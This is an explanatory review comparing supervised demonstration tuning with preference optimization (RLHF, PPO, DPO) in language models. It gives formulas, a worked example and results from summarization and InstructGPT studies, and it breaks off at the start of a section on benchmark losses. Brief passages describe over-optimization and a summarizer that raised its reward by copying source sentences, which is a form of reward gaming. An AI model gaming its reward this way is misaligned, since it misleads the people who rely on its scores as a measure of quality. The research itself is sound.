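# Supervised Demonstration Tuning and Preference Optimization in Language Models: What the Comparisons Show

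## What are the two methods, and how are they compared?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, engineers adjust the model to raise the probability it assigns to each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with a good answer, a bad one, or more questions like those on an exam paper.

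Developers therefore train the base model further before they offer it as an assistant, mainly in two ways. Supervised demonstration tuning, or SFT (for supervised fine-tuning), raises the probability of example answers that people have written or selected as good. Preference optimization uses judgements of which of two answers is better; its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many assistants are trained with both, in that order. Since about 2019 researchers have tried to measure what preference optimization adds to SFT, mostly in summarization, instruction following and dialogue, and the result depends a good deal on how they set up the comparison.

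### Tuning on demonstrations

The data for SFT are prompts paired with answers. For each pair the model computes the probability of the whole demonstrated answer y given the prompt x, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens one after another. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is

SFT loss = −log p(y | x)

The loss is 0.69 for a demonstrated answer with probability 0.5, and 3.0 for one with probability 0.05. Pretraining minimises the same kind of loss, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), so SFT changes only the training text, not the objective.

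A model has the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If seven demonstrators in ten answer a prompt one way, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer seven times in ten. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes supervised training as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the training data and the model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

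SFT trains a model to copy the whole distribution of demonstrations, including the careless ones. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, list this as one of three weaknesses of the method. Another is that the loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. The third is a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model predicts each token from human-written text, but in use it continues its own text, and a small early mistake can lead to situations that the demonstrations never covered. Removing careless answers from the data helps with the first weakness, because the model then copies a better set.

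Training on demonstrations teaches a model to imitate what people do, while training on preferences teaches it to produce what they approve of. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer would want the model to recognise the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject, as it would if it imitated people faithfully. There is also a practical argument for using preferences, since people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu and colleagues point out. For qualities such as tone or politeness, there may be no single correct answer to write.

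### Tuning on preferences

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to language models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The label marks the longer answer as chosen, but does not show how strongly it was preferred, or whether the name or the caveat was the reason.

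To turn such labels into something trainable, most work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, the reward r, and that the chance of a judge choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set one by shifting their scores so that the human-written summaries in the dataset averaged 0.

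A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. The usual recipe takes a language model, often the one that SFT has just produced, replaces its output layer with one that yields a single number, and trains it on the pairs with the loss

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The language model can then be trained using the reward model's scores. Korbak and colleagues show that if the only objective is to maximise reward, the best solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, or spreads it over the top answers if several tie. Even a perfect reward model would not prevent this collapse, because any probability left on a lower-scoring answer reduces the average reward.

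The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a cost on how far the tuned model moves from its starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, borrowed it from earlier work on dialogue and music generation. Write p₀ for the starting model and p for the model in training. The quantity to maximise becomes

r(answer) − β · log[ p(answer) / p₀(answer) ]

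where β (beta) is the price of departure. Besides preserving variety, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model had its training. Farther away, the reward model's scores stop meaning much, and hard training can raise the score while real quality falls, a failure that researchers call over-optimization.

Most early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. PPO repeats a loop in which the current model generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and the algorithm shifts probability toward answers that scored above expectation and away from those that scored below. An additional network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO also clips each update so that no single batch can change the model abruptly. This process takes a lot of compute; Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days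 on the PPO stage for a model of 6.7 billion parameters.

With the penalty in place, the best possible tuned model has an exact formula. Its probability for an answer is proportional to the starting probability times an exponential of the reward:

p*(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) · exp( r(answer) / β )

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof. The penalised objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and this target. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the objective is highest when the tuned model equals the target. Korbak and colleagues interpret the target's formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

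Preference optimization under a KL penalty reweights answers that the starting model could already produce, so an answer with a starting probability near zero needs an enormous reward to become likely. PPO only approximates the ideal reweighting. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a task with a known reward, where they could compute the ideal model's score directly. PPO was well short of that score after two million training episodes, though longer training closed most of the gap.

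Best-of-N serves the same goal without further training of the language model. It draws N answers, scores them with the reward model and keeps the top one. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, labellers judged best-of-N and PPO answers to be of similar quality, while the PPO model had moved farther from its starting point. However, best-of-N takes more computation to use. The best-of-128 baseline that Rafailov and colleagues ran in dialogue generates 128 answers for every one that a user would read.

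Direct preference optimization (DPO), their own method, drops the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for p* and solves it for the reward:

r(answer) = β · log[ p*(answer) / p₀(answer) ] + β · log Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, where only the gap between two rewards counts. What remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

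DPO loss = −log σ( β · log[ p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ] − β · log[ p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ] )

Here p₀ is the reference model, normally the SFT model, and it stays frozen. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger adjustment when the model's current ranking of the pair is more wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. DPO usually trains on a stored set of pairs, whereas PPO learns from answers the model has just generated. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of the field around this difference.

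### Three answers, worked through

For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, one excellent, one adequate and one wrong. Their shares in the demonstrations are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and their rewards are 2, 1 and −1.

| Answer | Reward | Share in the demonstrations | After SFT | After preference optimization, β = 1 | After preference optimization, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
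| Adequate | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Wrong | −1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

SFT reproduces the shares of 0.2 for the excellent answer, 0.7 for the adequate one and 0.1 for the wrong one. Preference optimization starts here from the SFT model. At β = 1, it multiplies 0.2 by e² (giving 1.48), 0.7 by e (1.90) and 0.1 by 1/e (0.04), then divides each result by the total of 3.42. The wrong answer almost disappears, but the adequate one is still the most common because it started with a much larger share than the excellent one. Lowering β to 0.25 weakens the penalty for departing from the SFT model, and the excellent answer becomes the most common.

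The same numbers satisfy the DPO identity. At β = 1, the logarithms of tuned share divided by starting share are 0.77, −0.23 and −2.23. The gaps between successive values are 1 and 2, the same as the gaps between the rewards.

This does not make SFT the worse method. If an editor kept only the excellent demonstrations, the model trained on them would give the excellent answer every time. The formula also applies in the same way whether or not the rewards are right. If the reward model mistakenly gave the wrong answer a 5, the tuned model would produce that answer almost always at β = 0.25.

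### Win rates

Nobody can observe quality directly, so nearly all the comparisons report a win rate, the share of answer pairs in which a judge prefers a given system's answer. Liu and colleagues define it more generally as the probability that one system's answer is preferred, averaged over prompts and over the answers each system might produce. For the three answers above, if judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula and split evenly on identical answers, the model tuned at β = 1 beats the SFT model 58% of the time, and the one tuned at β = 0.25 beats it 69% of the time. A model that always gave the excellent answer would win only 71% of the time, because judges are noisy and the SFT model sometimes gives the excellent answer too. A win rate of 70% can therefore be close to the maximum.

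Evaluators may compare a system's answers with another system's or with reference answers, the human-written answers that come with the dataset. Reference answers are convenient because every system can be compared with the same ones. But a win rate against them depends on how good they are, and two systems' win rates against the same answers do not establish which system would win in a direct comparison.

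The choice of judge also matters. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers who trained it. A high score shows that the model has been fitted to those people's judgements, including their quirks, but does not show whether those judgements match the quality the researchers had in mind. In their own project, the researchers picked the same summary out of four as the hired labellers only 46% of the time on Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and random guessing would produce 25% agreement.

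Many later studies replace people with a judge model, a language model that reads both answers and picks the better one. This is cheap, but a judge that agrees with people on most single comparisons can still produce different win rates. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 67 to 70% of comparisons between DPO and PPO summaries, while people agreed with one another on 65%. When an SFT model's summaries were compared with a PPO model's, however, people preferred the SFT summary 43% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 27% of the time, or 32% when the instructions also asked which summary was more concise. The human sample was small (122 respondents), but this was a comparison between supervised and preference-trained models, and GPT-4 favored the preference-trained one more than people did.

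### Why the contest is seldom between rivals

In the standard pipeline, SFT is part of both methods, because RLHF starts from an SFT model rather than directly from the base model. Stiennon and colleagues first trained a supervised model on Reddit summaries. They used it to generate the initial summaries for labelling, started both the reward model and the PPO model from its weights, and used it as the reference for the KL penalty and as the baseline for comparison. DPO also needs a reference model, one that gives the chosen answers a reasonable probability, so where Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for dialogue, they trained one on the chosen answers alone.

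There are good engineering reasons for this order. The formula for p* can only reweight outputs the starting model can already produce, and labellers learn little from comparing two incoherent answers. Zhao and colleagues fairly describe the methods as stages of one pipeline, each of which fixes a different shortcoming. But this order limits what the comparisons can show. A study that compares SFT with SFT followed by preference optimization measures the value of the added stage, but not whether more or better demonstrations would have produced the same improvement.

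Ziegler and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize in three ways: by PPO straight from the base model, by SFT alone, and by SFT followed by PPO. Labellers preferred PPO from the base model to SFT alone on 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles, and to SFT followed by PPO on 80% and 74%. But the preferred model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that some labellers had rewarded copying because they used it as a quick check for accuracy.

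### What a fair test holds equal

Comparisons should use the same base model, prompts, labelling effort, answer length and sampling temperature for both methods, so that a difference in win rate reflects the methods. Published comparisons usually match only some of these.

The base model is the easiest factor to hold constant, though studies don't always do so cleanly. Stiennon and colleagues found that they had trained their supervised baselines at lower numerical precision than their PPO models, a handicap they estimated as equivalent to less than a 20% difference in model size. The mismatch was larger in the dialogue experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, who tried a PPO-trained model that others had released. They found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the untuned base model in their experiment, so they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. The released model's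 failure is weak evidence about PPO because its base model and training code both differed from those in their experiment.

Differences in prompts can also skew a comparison, though less obviously. PPO needs only prompts, not reference answers, so it can train on ones that SFT cannot use. DPO, like SFT, can use only prompts that come with answers. In the Reddit work, Stiennon and colleagues ran PPO on a pool of 287,790 posts, while the filtered set for supervised training held 123,169.

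Comparisons almost never match the two methods on labelling effort. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that a fair supervised baseline would have needed as much labeller time for new demonstrations, and that they could not afford this. Answer length also affects the comparison, because judges often favour longer answers and preference training tends to produce them.

Sampling temperature sets how random the model's choices are. At 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token. Preference optimization has already concentrated the model's probability, so a higher temperature tends to hurt an SFT model more. Stiennon and colleagues found that on ROUGE, a score for word overlap with the reference summary, their supervised models scored slightly higher than their preference-optimized models at temperature 0 and lower at higher temperatures. They used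 0 for every model in the final human evaluations. Higher temperatures can hurt PPO models too. In the summarization test of Rafailov and colleagues, PPO won 57% of comparisons with the reference summaries at temperature 0 but did no better than the untuned base model at high temperatures. DPO won 61% in its best setting and declined less as the temperature rose.

The three-answer example, with temperature applied to whole answers for simplicity, shows the danger. At temperature 1, the model tuned at β = 1 beats the SFT model 58% of the time. At temperature 0, both models always give the adequate answer, so preference training has no measured benefit. For the model tuned at β = 0.25, the win rate against the SFT model instead rises from 69% at temperature 1 to 73% at temperature 0.

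## Did preference-trained summarizers beat supervised ones?

Preference-trained summarizers beat supervised ones in most human evaluations, often by wide margins. Some wins in the early experiments are much more meaningful than others, depending on what the labellers rewarded and on the quality of the summaries the supervised models learned to imitate.

### A summarizer that copied

Ziegler and colleagues used two datasets. TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") pairs Reddit posts with the short summaries their posters added. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with the highlights the news sites published with them. For each post or article, hired labellers saw four machine-written summaries and picked the best. The researchers collected up to 60,000 of these choices while PPO was running, so that the labellers kept judging text from a recent version of the model. They also retrained the reward model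 19 times during this process.

The model that went straight from pretraining to PPO had win rates of 97% and 80% over SFT. It also beat the human-written reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. That result worried the researchers because the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. The model trained with SFT before PPO copied 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news.

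The lead-3 baseline needs no training and copies the first three sentences of the source. Labellers preferred it to the SFT model on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, and to the preference-trained PPO model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles. After 60,000 human judgements, the PPO model therefore did slightly worse than a simple copying rule. It was somewhat selective about what it copied, reproducing the first three words of 28% of all Reddit posts but of only 0.2% of those that opened with a filler such as "hi" or "so". This selectivity may not come from preference training, because the untuned base model also skipped those openings.

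Copying did make the summaries truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model and counted those that made only statements the source supported:

| Model | Accurate on Reddit | Accurate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no tuning | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| SFT, then PPO | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| PPO from the base model | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

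The SFT model paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences into false statements. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, so it was reasonable for them to prefer copied sentences to fluent but inaccurate ones. Ziegler and colleagues did not think this fully explained the preference, since labellers also preferred lead-3 to human-written summaries. They concluded that the labellers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had hoped to teach. The low agreement between labellers and researchers fits that conclusion. The paper's main text reports 46% agreement, but it may have been lower, since an appendix table gives 38%.

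The models ranked differently on ROUGE, a word-overlap metric. PPO from the base model scored below SFT on both datasets, and SFT followed by PPO scored above either. The ROUGE scores therefore suggest that preference training works best after SFT, whereas the labellers' judgments suggest that starting with SFT makes it less effective.

### The same task with better labels

A year later, much of the same team tried again. Stiennon and colleagues used larger models in the style of GPT-3, but the change in labelling probably mattered most.

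"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" started from about three million Reddit posts. It removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens. It then kept a post only if its reference summary had between 24 and 48 tokens, which limits how much length alone can sway a judge. This left 123,169 posts, with about 5% held out for validation. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships, so the dataset covers a narrower range of topics than Reddit as a whole.

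The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing instructions. New labellers then went through paid training, where they learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some pairs and why. The researchers kept only those who worked quickly enough and agreed with them often enough. Before seeing the post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, since an ambiguous summary can look clear to someone who has read the post. The labeller then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. Between 10 and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could track agreement. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room and held office hours. They collected labels in large batches between training runs rather than during PPO, which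 gave them time to catch bad work.

In a test on pairs from the smaller supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement was lower, at an estimated 73%, over the whole training set and was also 73% in the main evaluation. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because guessing yields 50% agreement on pairs but 25% with the four options used then. Unlike in 2019, the labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

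The new labellers also had different tastes. In 2019, lead-3 beat the Reddit reference summaries 97% of the time, but in the new evaluations, simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. The filtering and the tighter length limit may explain part of the reversal, but probably not all of it.

A preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the finished dataset of 64,832 comparisons, beat the reference summaries 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times larger beat them 43% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the small model would beat the large one about 67% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model did better still, beating the references about 65% of the time even after a correction for length. Preference training therefore improved these summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did. But without a supervised baseline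 of equal labelling effort, we can't tell which method uses labellers' time better.

To find out what had improved, the team asked labellers to rate summaries from 1 to 7 on four axes: coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes), accuracy (whether the post supports its statements), coherence (how easy it is to read without the post) and overall quality. The preference-trained models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four. Coverage improved most and was closely correlated with overall quality across models. Coherence had less room to improve because every model scored well on it. The 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

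One of the paper's examples shows the change in coverage. A young man asks for advice on his first real date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The supervised model's summary says he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and do. The preference-trained model's summary adds that it is his first date, that they will cycle, and that he is nervous and excited. It is also longer, and better coverage usually takes more words.

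Copying does not explain this win. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, the share was 46% after preference training and 49% after SFT alone. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, it was higher after preference training (53%) than after SFT alone (49%), but neither figure is close to wholesale copying.

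The reward model also responded to more than surface features. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which barely affects word-overlap metrics, the reward model scored the original higher in 97% of cases.

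### News articles without news training

The Reddit models had never trained on news summaries, so the researchers used CNN/DailyMail to test whether they had learned to summarize or only to please judges of Reddit posts. Models tuned on Reddit write summaries about half as long as those of models tuned on news. A judge choosing between a one-sentence summary and a three-sentence one is mostly deciding how much brevity matters, and the two groups overlapped too little in length for a statistical correction to be reliable. The researchers therefore had labellers rate each summary on the 1-to-7 Likert scale instead of comparing summaries directly, and looked at how ratings varied with length.

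| Summarizer | Average length in characters | Average overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 6.7B, shown example news summaries | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| SFT and PPO on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B model tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |

The preference-trained Reddit model came within 0.15 points of a model of the same size trained on news highlights. SFT on Reddit didn't transfer at this size, leaving the model slightly worse than the base model with a few examples in its prompt. The gap between the methods was similar for the smaller models, which scored 4.86 after preference training and 4.26 after SFT.

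Length still accounts for part of the gap, because longer summaries also get higher ratings. The preference-trained summaries averaged 48 characters longer than those of the SFT model from Reddit. In the team's regressions, 100 extra characters were worth 0.38 points for the SFT model and 0.87 for the preference-trained one, so the extra length would explain about 0.2 to 0.4 points of the 0.84-point gap, leaving at least half unexplained.

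The copying rule ranked first, ahead of the human-written highlights, which often left out facts that a reader would have learned from the headline. Nearly matching these reference highlights is therefore a modest standard on this dataset. The difference between the two Reddit-trained models is more informative, because neither was trained to summarize news and the same raters judged both.

### Summaries of whole books

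Labellers can read a post or an article in a minute or two. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) summarized novels averaging more than 100,000 words, too long for a labeller or a GPT-3 model limited to 2,048 tokens to take in at once. Their system split each book into about 200 passages, summarized each one, joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, summarized each group, and repeated the last two steps until one summary was left. Labellers therefore only had to write or compare summaries of short texts. Training followed the usual order of SFT (which the paper calls behavioural cloning) and then reinforcement learning.

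The evaluation used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which came out too late to be in the models' training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the other labeller's summary along with those from the models. At 175 billion parameters, the preference-trained models scored significantly higher than the SFT model, but at 6 billion the advantage was smaller. The researchers tried three temperatures for the SFT models on the test books and reported the best, which favoured SFT in this respect.

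Summaries from both methods were far from human quality. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received 6 out of 7, and over 15% received 5. The summaries tended to read as lists of events. More preference training didn't always help. Models trained only on the first part of each tree did about as well as those trained on all of it, and the last 175-billion-parameter model trained on full trees was noticeably worse than the one before it. Errors low in the tree carry upward, and a labeller who sees only the lower-level summaries can't always catch them. In one case, a character in *Pride and Prejudice* is asked for her hand in a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal because the passage alone was ambiguous.

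The preference-trained book models had also learned from much more data than the SFT models. To address this, Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment with a 6-billion-parameter model on single passages from the openings of books, using the same trained labellers for both kinds of data. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and then 5,000 comparisons was about as good as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. But a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons was clearly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. By that point, more demonstrations brought little improvement, while comparisons still helped.

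Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect. Collecting 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons took about as much labeller time as 13,300 demonstrations, so the better model needed a third less labeller time. The experiment covers one model size, one round of reinforcement learning and one kind of short text. Still, it is much better evidence for the method than the Reddit result, because the SFT model had a fair labelling budget and its demonstrations came from people who knew what the researchers wanted.

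### Supervised tuning on improved summaries

People can also tell a model what is wrong with its answer. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, using just 100 posts from the Reddit task. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model already tuned to follow instructions, summarized each post. The researchers wrote comments on each summary, and InstructGPT used them to produce 20 revisions. The researchers then used an automatic similarity score to select the revision closest in meaning to the comments, and tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the selected revisions by ordinary SFT.

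Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit posters' own 51% of the time. The rate was 44% for a GPT-3 model tuned on InstructGPT's first drafts and 35% for InstructGPT itself. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the advantage over tuning on first drafts is suggestive at best. The experiment also did not include a model tuned on human-written summaries.

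In the follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), hired annotators worked on 5,000 training posts. For each post, they chose between two model summaries, commented on the most important flaw in a third, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the original Reddit ones 72% of the time. The researchers used this new kind of human summary as a training target and as the standard against which they compared each model on 698 test posts.

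| Model | Win rate against the new human summaries |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, no further tuning | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 tuned on that model's first drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 tuned on the human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 tuned on drafts revised with feedback | 31.3% |
| The same, with best-of-64 | 50.8% |

These figures are lower than the previous year's 51%, but they were measured against stronger summaries. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 31.3% win rate against summaries that beat Reddit's 72% of the time corresponds to a win rate of roughly 54% against Reddit's.

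Tuning on revised drafts beat tuning on human summaries by 2.4 points, about one standard error of the difference. That is weak evidence alone, but revised drafts also did better with 100 and 1,000 training posts, and the researchers had chosen the training settings that worked best for the human summaries. At the least, the human summaries gave no advantage as a training target, even though they were better summaries than the revisions. In 74% of cases, the human summaries addressed the most important flaw that annotators had found in the first draft, although their writers were not working from the annotators' comments. The revisions did so in 57% of cases.

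Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the revisions were easier to learn. Before any tuning, GPT-3 had a lower loss on them than on the human summaries. After tuning on 1,000 examples, the model trained on revisions also predicted unseen revisions better than the model trained on human summaries predicted unseen human summaries. But tuning on revisions moved the model farther from the original GPT-3, as measured by KL divergence, than tuning on human summaries did. The researchers had expected the opposite and had no settled explanation.

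The largest gain came from preference data. The team trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the annotators' choices between pairs, then used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the model tuned on revisions. This raised the win rate to 50.8%, level with the human writers. That figure comes from a separate evaluation with different competing summaries, so comparisons with the rest of the table are approximate. But best-of-64 selection also lifted the instruction-tuned model above every tuned model, without further tuning. Selecting with a reward model changed the win rate by almost twenty points, compared with about four for changing the supervised target.

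### How good was the supervised target?

On Reddit, the supervised model nearly matched the posters it was trained to imitate, earning a perfect rating for 20% of its summaries compared with their 23%. The preference-trained model earned one for 45%, and much of the gap between the two models therefore came from the data the supervised model imitated. More training on the same summaries probably would not have closed that gap. The limits of the data may also explain why a model ten times larger still lost to the posters' summaries more often than it won.

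The 2023 experiment suggests that better demonstrations would have fixed only part of the problem. A perfect imitator of the new human summaries would have won 50% of comparisons with them, but the model tuned on 5,000 of them won 28.9%. Some of that shortfall may come from the sampling temperature of 1.0, which tends to hurt supervised models. The rest is the model's failure to match the human summaries. Careful summaries by paid writers are harder to match than careless ones by Reddit posters, so as the demonstrations improve, the limit on SFT shifts from the quality of the examples to the model's ability to reproduce them.

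That limit doesn't apply to preference training in the same way, because preference training only reweights summaries the model can already write. This would explain why comparisons became more effective than demonstrations in the book experiment only after the first 10,000 demonstrations. Until then, the model was still learning to write a decent summary of a passage, and demonstrations were about as good as comparisons for teaching that skill.

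## Does preference training also help with instructions and dialogue?

Preference training also helps with instructions and dialogue. In the best-known experiment, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers preferred the preference-trained model's answers to those of a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. The results are harder to interpret than those for summaries because people ask an assistant for many different things, and because some of the main dialogue studies used a prompted model as the baseline, not a supervised one.

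### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method used for the Reddit summaries to requests from OpenAI's customers. Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models, where customers were using earlier versions of InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations. About 46% of the requests were for open-ended writing, such as a short story, 12% were general questions, 11% were for brainstorming, and only 4% were for summaries. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from each customer and tested the models on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

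The researchers used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors to supply the labels. The contractors first wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. This is a quick way to collect comparisons, because ranking four answers gives 6 preference pairs and ranking nine gives 36. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the pairs. Finally, they used PPO with a KL penalty to train language models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against the same reward model.

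The SFT model in the comparisons was a strong baseline. Its loss on unseen demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but more passes kept improving its ratings from people and from the reward model. The researchers therefore trained it for 16 passes and used the reward model to select the final version, so the supervised baseline also relied partly on preference data. PPO started from a different supervised model, trained for only two passes through the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The experiment therefore compares two separately tuned recipes, and the difference between their results only approximates the effect of adding PPO.

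### The gain from each stage

The researchers measured each model by how often labellers preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. GPT-3 did worst. Adding a few-shot prompt, a prefix meant to get GPT-3 to follow instructions, helped considerably, SFT helped more, and PPO helped most. Labellers preferred the PPO models to GPT-3 at all three sizes. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model to the original GPT-3, with or without the few-shot prompt, although the original GPT-3 is more than 100 times larger.

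The paper gives exact win rates only for the largest models. "InstructGPT" here means the final version, which was also trained on some pretraining text during PPO.

| Comparison at 175 billion parameters | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% (± 4) |
| InstructGPT against SFT | 73.4% (± 2) |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% (± 4) |
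| InstructGPT against GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN against SFT | 29.8% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 against SFT | 26.8% (± 2) |

PPO contributed more than half of the total gain over GPT-3, if gaps on the Bradley–Terry scale add up as the formula assumes. The PPO model's 85% win rate over GPT-3 is a gap of 1.73, and its 73.4% win rate over the SFT model is a gap of 1.02. SFT would then account for the remaining 0.72, which corresponds to a 67% win rate over GPT-3.

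But the gaps don't add up well in this experiment. By the same arithmetic, InstructGPT should have beaten the FLAN and T0 models 87% and 88% of the time, but it beat them 78% and 79% of the time. Direct comparisons between models that are far apart seem to produce smaller gaps than the formula predicts. The 85% is probably too low for the same reason, so 67% probably understates what SFT added. The few-shot result is also puzzling, because InstructGPT beat prompted GPT-3 and the SFT model by about the same margin, even though the SFT model ranked higher than prompted GPT-3. We can conclude only that SFT and PPO each made a large difference, and that PPO's contribution was not clearly the smaller one.

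FLAN and T0 are public collections of academic language tasks, rewritten as instructions. Versions of GPT-3 trained on about a million examples from one or the other lost to the version trained on the contractors' demonstrations by almost as much as that version lost to InstructGPT, so changing the demonstrations mattered about as much as adding preference training. Ouyang and colleagues note that these collections favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. A study that used one of these collections as its SFT baseline would have made preference training look much better than it did here.

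The result held with other judges. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The team also divided its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. This partly addresses the concern that a preference-trained model only learns its own labellers' quirks, although the new contractors came from the same hiring platforms as the old ones.

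The prompts also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because people had written them for models that follow instructions. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly overall, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

At the largest model size, preference training took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), compared with 4.9 for SFT. Both are small next to the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

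### What happened to benchmark scores

PPO made the model worse at several standard language tasks, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models. The prompts included a few worked examples for every task except TruthfulQA, which uses a fixed set of sample questions and answers. HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores are percentages, and the other tasks use their usual 0-to-100 scores.

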